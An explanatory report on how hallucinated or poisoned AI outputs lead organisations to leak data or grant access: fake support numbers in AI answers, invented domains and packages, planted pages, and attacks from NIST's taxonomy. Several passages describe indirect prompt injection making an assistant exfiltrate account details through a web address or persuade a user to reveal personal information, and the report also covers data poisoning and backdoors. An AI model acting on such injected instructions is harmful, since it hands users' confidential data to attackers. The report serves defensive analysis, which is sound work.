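# How False or Poisoned AI Outputs Lead Organisations to Disclose Data or Grant Access

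## How a false output becomes a disclosure

Organisations now use machine-learning models to answer many of the small factual questions in office work, such as which number to call, which page to log in on, or whether an attachment is safe. A model's output can be text, a link, code, a score, a verdict or a request to use a tool. It can be wrong because the model made a mistake or because someone tampered with the model or the material it uses. An organisation that acts on a wrong output can give an outsider confidential data or access to its network.

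An accounts clerk with a query about an invoice might ask her company's AI assistant for the supplier's support number. The assistant searches the web, finds a page that a fraudster put there, and returns the fraudster's number. She calls it, the man who answers asks her to confirm the account, and she reads out the details.

The clerk is invented, but Alex Rivlin, a Las Vegas estate broker, did much the same. Jacobs's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* reports that Rivlin wanted to book a shuttle for a cruise and got a false number for Royal Caribbean from Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear with its search results. The man who answered knew the shuttle services in Venice, quoted fees and waived some of them. Rivlin gave his card details and agreed to pay $768. By the next day, charges from an unfamiliar company had appeared, and he had to cancel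 the card. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* mentions a planted support number for HP printers, which is closer to the clerk's case. However, the victims in these reports are consumers, and none of the reports gives a count of company staff affected.

### The chain and its formula

In the clerk's case, the output was false, she acted on it, and an outsider received data. In other cases, software acts on the output, or the outsider receives access instead of data. Preventing any one of these three steps prevents the disclosure or the grant of access. If the clerk had compared the number with the one on the supplier's last invoice, the false answer would have wasted only a minute of her time.

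As arithmetic, the chain is:

expected disclosures = N × p × a × d

- N is the number of times people or programs consult the model over some period.
- p is the share of those consultations that return a false output an attacker can exploit. A wrong opening hour usually adds nothing to p, since no fraudster gains by it.
- a is the share of those outputs that someone or something acts on.
- d is the share of those actions that release data or access. If the clerk rings, grows suspicious and hangs up, the call counts towards a but not d.

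The formula counts disclosures whether or not they lead to losses. *The surprising new way scammers are fooling Google and cheating travelers* (The Points Guy, 2026) describes how Marcia Hannon called a number that Google displayed for Swiss International Air Lines and signed a card authorisation for the man who answered. American Express stopped the $4,500 charge, but the fraudster still had her authorisation.

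Published figures give a rough idea of some factors, including p. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots shopping questions about some 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15 per cent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 per cent and Gemini in 4 per cent. Some of those sites only sold knock-offs, and the rates may differ for questions about support numbers.

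Dagens PS's *5 000 samtal till falsk SAS-support* reports Norwegian figures on the number and length of calls to three fake airline support numbers. From 1 September, two telephone operators logged over 5,000 calls, of which just over 900 (roughly 18 per cent) lasted more than ten minutes. Scammers had also spread the numbers on Instagram, so some callers may never have consulted an AI system, and the length of a call is a poor measure of what the caller gave away.

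Counts of planted material are even less informative about a and d. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports attacks on the names of 374 brands. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers rang some of the planted numbers and reached people posing as support staff. The number of callers those people deceived is unknown.

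Multiplying figures from separate studies is risky because the factors are rarely independent. Each share is conditional on the one before it, so the product is exact when all four values describe the same set of consultations. But a firm's consultations fall into groups, such as those about a famous airline or an obscure local supplier, and each group has its own values. The true total is the sum of N × p × a × d over the groups, which can be well above or below the product of the overall averages.

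An attacker can also raise p and a together. A scammer who plants one number on many sites makes a model more likely to pick it up. Dan Lasker, one of the researchers in the Globes report, says people find a number entirely trustworthy when an AI system states it as fact and several sources corroborate it. Smaller brands fared worst in Podqi's test, and a clerk is probably less likely to know a small supplier's real number. The two factors can instead move in opposite directions. ChatGPT attached warnings to risky sites in 24 per cent of its responses, which should lower a for those sites.

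### How a model comes by its answer

A model acquires its behaviour in training, when a program feeds it examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the examples. Language models, the kind behind chat assistants, first learn general patterns from an enormous body of text, much of it from public websites. Developers then fine-tune them by training them further on material selected for a particular purpose.

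Once a trained model is deployed, meaning people put it to use, its parameters normally stay fixed. The model computes each answer from those parameters and the text it is given, such as the user's question and the developer's standing instructions. It writes by predicting likely continuations, and nothing in that process checks whether, for example, a telephone number exists. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces without any tampering.

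The supplier may have changed its number since training ended, or the training text may never have included it. Many assistants therefore use retrieval, which means they fetch documents or web pages when the user asks a question and give them to the model to use in its answer. The clerk was using an answer engine, a chatbot or search product that retrieves web pages and returns a written answer. Retrieval gives the model fresher information, but it also lets anyone who can publish a page supply part of the answer.

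In an agent, a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending requests or installing software. The surrounding program prompts the model, reads its output, runs the tool specified there, and returns the result to the model for the next step. If the clerk had told an agent to settle the invoice query, the agent could have looked up the supplier's contact address and sent the account details there itself.

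A language model receives all this material as one stream of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and instructions do not arrive through separate channels. The model can therefore treat a sentence in a web page as a command.

### From integrity to confidentiality

In security engineering, "integrity" means that data and systems have not been improperly altered and do what their owners intend. "Confidentiality" means that only those entitled to information can obtain it. A wrong support number is a failure of integrity, but it does not by itself disclose any confidential information.

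The false output leads to a breach of confidentiality through the clerk's own permissions. She is allowed to open the supplier's account and discuss it with the supplier, and the company's access controls check her identity but not that of the person on the other end of the telephone. The fraudster needs no password, because the false output has changed only who receives an otherwise routine disclosure. The company's logs will show an authorised employee opening a record she often opens.

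This helps explain the reply that the researchers in the Globes report received from most of the impersonated companies they contacted. The companies' security teams regarded the problem as neither their responsibility nor within their power to fix, because nobody had breached their internal systems. That reason is correct as far as it goes, since it is the caller who discloses the information.

Access can pass to an outsider in the same way. Dagens PS's *Googles AI-svar serverar bluffnummer* describes frauds in which a supposed support agent asks the caller to install AnyDesk or TeamViewer, two genuine remote-control programs. Antivirus software raises no alarm because the programs are legitimate. On the clerk's machine, either one would let the fraudster see, and perhaps operate, whatever she can. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* reports a related case in which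 a man posing as support for the delivery service Swiggy Instamart asked a caller to share their screen. The service has no support number, so any number given for it would have been false.

### Where the attacker acts

The clerk can end up in contact with the fraudster in several ways, and each needs its own defence. The table sorts them by where the attacker acts and lists the nearest class for each in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the taxonomy's current edition in March 2025.

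| Where the attacker acts | The clerk's case by this route | Nearest class in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere in the system | The assistant invents a web address for the supplier, and a fraudster registers it | None |
| Retrieved sources | The assistant repeats a number from a page that the fraudster planted | Indirect prompt injection |
| Training data | The fraudster seeds the training text with the wrong number | Data poisoning |
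| The finished model or tool | The company installs a model that somebody altered before release | Model poisoning, a supply chain attack |
| Content that gives orders | An email instructs the assistant to swap the number, and it complies | Indirect prompt injection |
| The input to a classifier | The fraudster alters a fake invoice until the mail filter rates it safe | Evasion |

A phantom domain is a web domain that a model invents for a real organisation and that an attacker has registered or could register. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. An attacker who controls the finished model can also install a backdoor. Indirect prompt injection is text in an email, page or file that a model reads and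 treats as an instruction. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and an adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misjudge it without changing what it actually is.

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, such as spam filters, from generative ones, which produce text or images. Within each type, they classify attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may aim to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity, compromise privacy or, with generative systems, bypass restrictions on use. The places in the table correspond most closely to the attacker's capabilities: control of training data, of the model, of the resources a model reads while in use, or of the inputs a deployed classifier judges.

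The taxonomy has no class for hallucination because it covers attacks and excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that arise without an adversary. That boundary is reasonable for a study of attacks on machine learning, but it leaves a gap for organisations, because a fraudster can register an address the model invented without tampering with the model.

Planted facts are harder to classify. When NIST announced the previous edition in January 2024, it listed evasion, poisoning, privacy and "abuse" as the four types of attack. Abuse covered false information inserted into a web page or document that an AI system then absorbs. The 2025 edition has no class of that name and treats poisoned retrieval sources under indirect prompt injection. This grouping makes sense because planted facts and hidden instructions both depend on control of something the model reads. However, the defences differ. Vassilev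 and colleagues list filtering instructions out of third-party material as one defence, but this would not remove a wrong telephone number from a page that contains no instructions.

Users can seldom tell from a false output whether it came from hallucination or a deliberate attack. Observers first attributed false telephone numbers in AI outputs to hallucination, according to Toyo Keizai's *ネットに大量にばらまかれた｢嘘の電話番号｣→AIが信じて人間が詐欺の被害に…｢LLM電話番号汚染詐欺｣巧妙な手口*. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape analysed them as a deliberate attack.

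### Two endings

In the clerk's case, somebody believes the false output and discloses the data. A program can make the same mistake, as when an agent looks up a false address and sends account details to it.

The output can also carry data out directly. Suppose the assistant can read the company's mail and ledger, and an email contains a hidden instruction. The assistant follows it and puts account details in a web address. The software around the assistant then requests that address from the fraudster's server, and the request delivers the details. This is exfiltration, the transfer of data out of an organisation to a party not entitled to it. It can happen even if nobody believes the output and the output contains no false statement. Vassilev and colleagues cite research on this sort of leak, including a case in which an email assistant forwards messages to an attacker's inbox.

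NIST's taxonomy also separates these two cases. It classes leaks as "privacy compromise", the field's usual term for a breach of confidentiality, and limits that class to information that is part of the AI system, such as its training data or the documents it can read. The class includes the assistant sending out the ledger but not the clerk reading out details on the telephone, because those details never passed through the assistant. In the clerk's case, the taxonomy covers only the integrity violation before her call.

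In the formula, a is close to one when software executes an output automatically, and d depends on what data the assistant can read and where it can send that data. A rule that staff must ring suppliers on a number already on file lowers a for the clerk but has no effect on the assistant that leaks data.

Some attacks combine both endings. Vassilev and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers injected instructions for a chatbot to persuade its user to reveal their name. The chatbot could then pass the name on by requesting a web address that the attacker controlled, or by suggesting that the user visit it. In the clerk's office, the assistant would ask her for the account number to find the right department, and she would type it in.

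## Web addresses and software packages that models invent

Suppose the clerk asks her assistant where to log in to a supplier's billing portal, and the assistant does not search the web. The model can only predict a likely address. Its training text contained many login addresses, most of them made up of the company's name, perhaps a word such as "login" or "billing", and a common ending such as ".com". A famous company's address probably appeared so often that the model reproduces it exactly. If a small supplier's address appeared rarely or never, the model has to construct one from the usual pattern. The result looks plausible, but the supplier may never have registered it.

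Models invent software packages in much the same way. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found AI tools using the name react-codeshift for an npm package that nobody had published. Aikido's *Slopsquatting AI Package Hallucination Attacks* explains the name as a blend of two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

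### Why the same inventions recur

A fraudster gains little by registering a name that a model invents only once. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had led models to invent a package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name reappeared in all ten runs in 43 per cent of cases, and in none of them in 39 per cent.

The split makes sense given how a model picks its words. Most systems add some randomness to the choice, controlled by a setting called temperature. A name invented because the model picked an unlikely word will rarely recur. But sometimes the invented name is the most likely continuation, and the model produces it repeatedly even with very little randomness. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted models to likelier words, the rate of invented packages rose slightly. Very high temperatures increased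 the rate a lot.

Different models sometimes invent the same package name, although in the same study 81 per cent of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models the same questions and found 104 names that all five invented. By his counts, those names were under 5 per cent of the 2,282 distinct inventions but about 42 per cent of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies at once.

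Churilov suggests two causes. AI companies train on much the same public text, including tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name instead of its registered one. Models also apply naming conventions to cases the conventions don't cover. If he is right, when one company corrects its model, the same error remains in other companies' models.

### One invented address, from question to theft

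Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* follows several phantom domains over time. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells domain filtering. On 8 March 2026, Unit 42's system queried two language models about the online marketplace of a national postal service. The models returned 13 addresses under one domain that nobody had registered. They included addresses for an administrative dashboard, a billing portal and a test version of the payment gateway. The dashboard's address appeared at all three temperature settings, including the one that makes output most predictable.

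On 31 March somebody registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace. The copy collected card details, bank transfers and identity documents. Its operator could also ask a victim for a one-time password and use it straight away.

Suppose a small firm sells through the real marketplace. Its bookkeeper asks an assistant for the billing portal and enters the firm's user name and password at the invented address it gives. The fraudster can then log in to the real marketplace as the firm. A developer at the firm asks a coding assistant for the payment gateway's test address and pastes the answer into the shop's software. Every time the build system (the server that assembles and tests the software) runs, it sends the firm's access key to that address. Whoever registers a domain controls every address under it, so the fraudster needs to buy only one domain to steal both the password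 and the key. The bookkeeper might notice something odd about the page, but the build system checks only that the connection is encrypted and that the server's certificate matches the domain. The domain's new owner can easily get such a certificate.

The firm is invented because Unit 42 documents no victim who reached a fake site through a model's answer. It also has no proof that the registrant got the domain from a model. Files on the server indicate that he used an AI coding assistant to write the site, and Unit 42 infers that he and its own system arrived at the name by the same mechanism. He could equally have thought of it himself, since fraudsters were combining brand names with obvious words long before language models existed.

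Another of Unit 42's cases fits that reading. In April 2025 somebody registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates and used it to collect the logins of companies' database administrators. Unit 42's models produced the same address 11 months later. Unit 42 argues that the two models cannot have learned such domains in training, because both models came out before anyone registered the domains. The argument does not apply to this domain, which was registered two months before one of the models came out in June 2025.

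### How often models invent addresses

The best-known figure comes from a 2025 test by the security company Netcraft, described in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Netcraft's researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models where to log in to 50 brands, using plain wording such as a user might type after losing a bookmark. The models returned 131 hostnames, and Netcraft opens by claiming that the brands did not control 34 per cent of them.

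A hostname is the full name of a server, such as login.example.com, while the domain is the part that somebody registers, here example.com. Netcraft's 131 hostnames belonged to 97 domains, and its breakdown counts those:

| Who held the domain | Domains | Share of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or an owner showing no active site | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

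The 34 per cent is therefore 33 of 97 domains, and the share of hostnames may be different. Neither figure is a share of answers. Each domain counts once, so a model that gave a bank's true address 99 times and an invented one once would score 50 per cent. Netcraft's table does not support its conclusion that more than one user in three could be sent to the wrong site. The 28 also include parked domains, which already have an owner, so an attacker could not simply register all of them.

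The test is more useful for showing which brands are at risk. Credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global companies. Netcraft attributes this to the smaller brands appearing less often in training data. An organisation's suppliers are often firms of that size.

Unit 42's June 2026 study is far larger, covering 913 brands with 685,339 prompts that produced 2.1 million distinct web addresses. The prompts were designed to draw out invented addresses, for example by assuming that a service existed and asking for its address. The two models tested were small, low-cost versions released in April and June 2025. An office cannot use the resulting rates to estimate how often its own assistant will be wrong.

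About 37 per cent of the addresses the models produced led nowhere, but most of those give an attacker no domain to buy. Roughly half of these dead addresses combined a real domain with a non-existent page, and another 39.5 per cent put an invented prefix in front of a real domain. Only 10.8 per cent, or about 87,630 addresses, used an unregistered domain, which is about 4 per cent of all the addresses produced. The headline figure of about 250,000 unregistered domains seems inconsistent with Unit 42's own breakdown, on which the upper limit appears to be 87,630.

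The choice of model affected the share of addresses that led nowhere more than the randomness setting did. The rates for the models were 44.6 and 27.5 per cent, while the rates for the settings were 34.6 per cent at the least random, 32.5 per cent at the middle and 43.1 per cent at the most random.

Unit 42 also counts over 13,229 confirmed malicious addresses, which are a separate problem from invented names that nobody has registered yet. These addresses are live sites that threat-intelligence systems had already flagged, and a model may have picked up some of them from its training text.

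The company says it predicted domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them, though the five successful predictions it lists range from 23 to 51 days. These five cases show that models invent some of the same names that fraudsters choose, but they are too few to show how large the overlap is.

Invented addresses also turn up in program code. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) put Stack Overflow questions to four older models from the GPT and Llama families. On average, between 1.67 and 3.35 per cent of the domains in each model's code were invented or had lapsed, and an attacker could have taken them over immediately. One lapsed domain had belonged to a JavaScript package that still had 433 downloads a week. Between 70 and 96 per cent of the build-system plugins that the models suggested could not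 be found. Such plugins run inside the build system and often have access to its passwords and keys.

### Invented packages

A false login address works only if somebody types in a password, whereas installing a package can be enough to run whatever code its author included. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that when a coding agent installs a malicious package, the attacker's code may run in the agent's environment, take data out and reach further into the network. Registering package names that models invent is called "slopsquatting", a term that SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

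The main peer-reviewed measurement is by Spracklen and colleagues, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked every package the models recommended. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7 per cent named a package that did not exist, and these included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 per cent. All of these models are now at least two years old.

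Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, had a rate of 4.8 per cent, which was higher than the rates of both Claude models but within the commercial range. The large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 had therefore closed. The lowest rate was about the same as the lowest in 2024, so the improvement over the two years was in the weaker models.

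A Python programmer writes "import cv2" to use a package registered as opencv-python, so counting cv2 as an invented name inflates these figures. Churilov made that mistake in his earlier versions. Correcting it and checking names against the live registries lowered his rates by about a fifth. He works alone, and he reused the 2024 questions, which the newer models may have been trained on. None of the models he tested is among the flagship models of autumn 2026, and none could look up a name before answering.

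The wording of a request can matter more than the choice of model. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine. The models invented packages in 0 to 10 per cent of cases on routine tasks and 40 to 73 per cent on prompts designed to elicit invented packages. An ordinary request for a recommendation has a similar effect. Li and Gao found that GPT-4o-mini's rate of invention for Python was 8 per cent when they asked a coding question and 37 per cent when they asked it to name a package.

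Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found, in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, that agents with web access often do not check a name before using it. Developers tend to ask for a code repository by its project name alone, so the agent has to supply the name of the account that owns it. The models the researchers queried got the owner wrong for 92 per cent of recently popular repositories. In tests of widely used coding assistants, the assistant fetched the researchers' substitute repository in 7 to 20 of every 20 attempts. The researchers chose names that models often get wrong, so everyday rates should be lower.

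### Who has registered the names

Researchers without malicious intent made the best-documented registrations of invented package names. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under one such name, huggingface-cli, and that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. According to Aikido, Alibaba had copied the false installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects. Eriksen registered another invented name, react-codeshift, before anyone else could. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* says that the name had spread to 237 repositories through copied agent instructions, and that the registry recorded agents trying to install it.

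There is less evidence of malicious registrations. Churilov checked the registries in November 2026 and found that someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 model-invented names in his study, about 1 per cent, in roughly six months. One of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some registrants may have been researchers or defenders reserving a name. He also found that models still suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously removed malware.

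His list of the names that all five models invent had been public by accident for most of that time, so he could test whether publication attracts attackers. Published names fared no worse than comparable unpublished ones, but the groups were so small that, if the normal rate is 1 per cent, the test would have reliably detected only a rise to about 10 per cent or more.

The largest campaign linked to invented names is PhantomRaven. Particle News' *Researchers Uncover PhantomRaven Campaign Flooding npm With 126 Credential Stealing Packages* summarises a report by Koi Security, which counted more than 86,000 downloads. The packages stole access tokens for npm and GitHub, cloud credentials and secrets from build systems. Koi says that coding assistants suggest some of the package names, while other packages imitated well-known tools, so not all the downloads can be attributed to false model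 outputs.

Other campaigns have no known connection with models. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes 846 malicious components, but nothing indicates that a model invented their names. DZone lists a malicious package called unused-imports as a case of slopsquatting, but says the attacker hoped developers would confuse it with a real package, a kind of mistake people made before they had coding assistants.

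### Why reputation filters miss a new domain

Many organisations filter web traffic by reputation, using lists of reported sites, feeds from known attack campaigns, and scores based on a domain's history. A newly registered domain has no history, so these filters have no record on which to block it. Unit 42 saw domains go from registration to malicious content within hours. Attackers can also delay detection by showing a harmless page to automated scanners and the fake one to human visitors.

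An organisation can instead block every recently registered domain. This also blocks some legitimate new sites, and a fraudster can get around it by registering a domain and waiting until it no longer counts as new.

### Defences specific to invented names

**Defensive registration.** A brand can buy the domains that models invent for it. Netcraft, which sells monitoring and takedown as the alternative, calls this impractical because the variations are endless. If a few invented domains account for much of the risk, as a few invented names do among Churilov's packages, a brand could still avoid much of it by buying only the most frequent ones. Invented domains may be more varied than invented packages, though. This defence is also open mainly to the brand, since the clerk's employer can hardly buy false domains for all of its suppliers.

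Package registries are better placed, since they can refuse a name at no cost. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. When Churilov disclosed an earlier version of his own list, PyPI's security team replied that 41 of his names could still be registered under its prohibitions and naming rules.

**Watchlists.** Unit 42 keeps a watchlist of the unregistered domains that its models produce and monitors whether anybody registers one. It detected the fake postal marketplace on the day of registration. The 23 days of warning before that helped the marketplace's customers only if somebody acted on the prediction. An organisation could block the listed domains in advance, which would cause almost no disruption while they have no legitimate site, but it would have to unblock any that a brand later registered for its own use. A watchlist covers only the brands and questions that somebody thought to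 try, and small suppliers are the most likely to be missing.

**Package allowlists.** Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a package exists fails once an attacker has registered the invented name. Raj and Sahu add a second layer, a classifier that uses a package's name and registry record, and their pipeline produced code free of invented packages in 76 per cent of runs. Li and Gao had models check that each package existed and then rewrite the code, which halved the rate of invented packages.

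An allowlist permits only packages that the organisation has already approved. Registering an invented name does not add it to the list. Spracklen and colleagues consider curated lists more effective than an existence check but blunt, because someone has to keep them up to date. The upkeep seems worth the effort on build systems, which hold valuable credentials and mostly install the same packages. It is harder to justify for a developer who tries out new packages every week. The list also depends on whoever approves additions. If that person asks a model whether an unfamiliar package is genuine, the model may wrongly confirm it, and the invented name may be added to the list.

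**Checking a domain's registration.** Unit 42 compares a domain's registrar, registration date, registrant and name servers with those of the brand's known domains. This can expose a fake domain on its first day, when reputation filters have no history for it. But privacy services often hide the registrant, and few clerks will make the comparison by hand. A clerk can instead use the address in the supplier's contract.

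Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace told SC Media that AI systems should replace the addresses they generate with ones taken from a source. This would remove invented addresses, but the answer would be only as reliable as the source. For code repositories, a simpler remedy is for developers to give the agent the full address, including the owner's account, so that it doesn't have to guess.

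## Planted web pages and documents that AI assistants repeat

An assistant that searches the web for a supplier's telephone number, instead of guessing it, may repeat a false one that a fraudster has published. A clerk who asks for the number then gets the wrong one, even though the model summarised its sources accurately. The planted text is a false statement of fact, unlike hidden text that gives the model instructions.

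### From the question to a single answer

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines ten answer engines, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and describes a common sequence of steps. Suppose a clerk asks for the phone number of a supplier's accounts department.

The model first decides whether the question needs a search. If it does, most products rewrite the question as one or more search queries. The clerk's question might become the supplier's name followed by "accounts department telephone".

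The software runs these queries on an outside search engine or the product's own index and collects pages. A ranking program then scores the pages for relevance. Many such programs convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and rank the passages closest to the query highest. A passage with a false telephone number can score as well as one with the true number, because the score does not measure accuracy.

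The software gives the model the question and the best passages, and the model writes one answer, usually with links to some of its sources. A conventional search would have shown the clerk a page of results, where she might have noticed two different numbers.

### Two conditions for a planted text

A planted text must be retrieved and must then determine the model's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Zou and colleagues, sets out both conditions for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. Zou and colleagues added five false texts per target question to collections of millions of texts, and got the answer they wanted about 90 per cent of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection because a planted text competes only with passages relevant to the same question.

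In the formula for expected disclosures, p is the share of consultations that return an exploitable false output. For planted text it breaks down into:

p = r × g

Here r is the share of consultations in which the planted text reaches the model, and g is the share of those in which it determines the answer. An attack can succeed only if both are above zero, and a defender can try to reduce either.

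The 90 per cent figure is for an attacker who can already put texts into the collection. On the open web, the attacker must also get a search engine to find and rank the page. Chen and colleagues similarly object that earlier studies of this kind test only parts of the process, in carefully crafted settings.

A passage's wording affects how highly a search system ranks it. In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), placing the question's words at the start of a passage often raised it from fifth place to first. The same change did far less for a randomly chosen passage. A fraudster's page about a supplier's accounts department is already on the right subject, so it stands to gain more from this change than an unrelated page would.

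Competition from genuine pages also affects whether an assistant repeats a planted one. Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending "Products" That Are Just Scams* describes a fake shop that ChatGPT recommended to people looking for Russell & Bromley handbags. The real retailer had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer had a website, so the fake had no official page to outrank. Anna Jones of the scam-checking service Ask Silver suggested that somebody might have poisoned the model's training data. Ordinary retrieval would explain the recommendation just as well, and the article doesn't include enough evidence to tell which was the cause.

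A BBC journalist got ChatGPT to describe him as a champion hot-dog eater by publishing one blog post. Probably no other page addressed the question. A small supplier may be nearly as exposed to a planted false phone number if its real one appears only on a badly indexed contact page.

The figures for r and g can differ greatly within one product. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested seven answer engines with queries based on known malicious sites. ChatGPT Search retrieved an average of 3.04 risky addresses per keyword query, more than most of the others, but cited only 13.2 per cent of them in its answers. Perplexity Pro retrieved fewer but cited 70.7 per cent. Doubao, a Chinese assistant, cited 67.6 per cent, mostly with a warning. These percentages are only a rough guide to g, because a model can cite a page without adopting its claims.

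### How often answers contain malicious links

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) comes closest to measuring the risk in everyday questions. In June 2026, the company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands, in wording a customer might use. It received 2,905 responses containing 20,706 links. Malicious links appeared in 1.7 per cent of responses and made up 0.28 per cent of all links.

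The percentages work out to about 58 malicious links in about 49 responses. Most of the affected responses therefore had one malicious link among several others, and the danger depended on which link the user chose. In one Copilot response, the first link led to a copy of Wells Fargo's login page. Perplexity returned the largest number of malicious results of the four products, though Netcraft gives no rate for each.

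At a rate of 1.7 per cent, a firm whose staff asked 1,000 such questions would receive about 17 answers with a malicious link. That estimate is uncertain for questions about suppliers, because large banks attract more phishing sites than a small manufacturer does but also have many more genuine pages to compete with the fakes. The test used questions about login pages, so it gives no rate for false telephone numbers.

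The 2026 test and Netcraft's 2025 test measured different things, so the 1.7 per cent should not be read as an improvement on the earlier 34 per cent. In the 2025 test, the brands did not control 34 per cent of the domains suggested by models without web search. The 2026 test covered products that search the web, counted only links to malicious sites, and reported shares of responses and of links.

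Netcraft argues that the risk has moved from invented addresses to live sites that attackers control. The two tests cannot establish this shift, because only the later one systematically examined answer engines. Oneindia mentions that the 2025 report already included a case of Perplexity suggesting a phishing site to someone who asked for Wells Fargo's address.

In a test by Luo and colleagues, 34 per cent of responses cited a malicious site directly and without a warning. In total, 47 per cent of responses were risky, including those that cited a malicious site with a warning or listed one only among the sources.

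| Test | Systems tested | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netcraft, 2025 | GPT-4.1 models without web search | Domains that the brand did not control | 34% of domains |
| Luo and colleagues, 2025 | Seven answer engines | Responses citing a malicious site without a warning | 34% of responses |
| Netcraft, 2026 | Four answer engines | Responses containing a malicious link | 1.7% of responses |

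Luo and colleagues found much higher rates largely because of how they chose their queries. For each of 100 live malicious sites, they had a model extract five keywords from the site's title, headings and description, and used those as the query. Every query therefore closely matched at least one malicious page. The study measures what answer engines do when a relevant malicious page exists, whereas Netcraft's test also reflects how often one turns up.

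Rewriting each keyword list as a natural question helped somewhat. The number of ChatGPT responses with no risky address rose from 39 to 60 out of 100, but Kimi and Doubao, two Chinese products, became less safe.

The researchers also compared the answer engines with Google and Bing on 40 further queries, and Google and Bing both returned malicious sites more often. This result favours the answer engines more than it should, because the researchers had reported all the malicious addresses to the answer engines' support teams before collecting the data, and the teams had begun to act on the reports.

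### Search spam and text written for answer engines

Fraudsters have manipulated search rankings for decades. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the legitimate practice of making a site rank well, while "black-hat" SEO breaks the search engines' rules, for example by building networks of worthless sites that link to one another. Generative engine optimisation is the equivalent for answer engines. Honest companies practise it too, which makes it difficult to filter out.

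Chen and colleagues tested the older kind of spam first. They collected 1,000 pairs of a search query and a spam site that Google had returned for it, then put each query to nine answer engines three times. The engines kept 99.78 per cent of the spam sites out of their final references. In 15.7 per cent of attempts, the engine did not search. Retrieval excluded the spam site in 98.2 per cent of the remaining attempts, and the summarising step dropped it in 85.2 per cent of the attempts where it had been retrieved.

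Much of this "blocking" did not involve identifying a site as bad. A site counted as blocked at retrieval if it was missing from the results, and a slight change to the query was often enough to remove it. When the researchers put the rewritten queries back into Google, 98.16 per cent failed to return the original spam site. ChatGPT did not search for 75.8 per cent of the queries, but in over two-thirds of those cases the reason was that it had classified the query as a statement that needed no search.

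The sample also favours the answer engines, because it contains only sites that had already succeeded on Google. Many of the queries were terms for illegal goods or services, and the rest were trending search terms. By contrast, a page with a false support number for a real supplier closely matches the clerk's question, and nothing about the subject would prompt a model to refuse.

The same researchers then tested pages written for answer engines. They put up 450 test sites for invented products in nine groups of 50, including one unaltered group and one that used an older spam technique. The two most effective approaches were anticipating the rewritten queries and dividing the text into shorter segments. Of the test sites that Perplexity retrieved, 19.8 per cent came from the group that anticipated queries and 28.1 per cent from the group with shorter segments, compared with 7.3 per cent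 from the unaltered group.

The data from this experiment do not support the conclusion Netcraft draws from it, that such techniques double the rate at which manipulated content reaches answers. The percentages are each group's share of the test sites that got through, so one group's share can double while the total stays the same. The questions also restricted the engines to the researchers' own domain, where the test sites competed only with one another. For Perplexity's final answers, every share is a multiple of 12.5 per cent, which suggests as few as eight appearances in all. ChatGPT's and Gemini's models refused to open any of the test pages.

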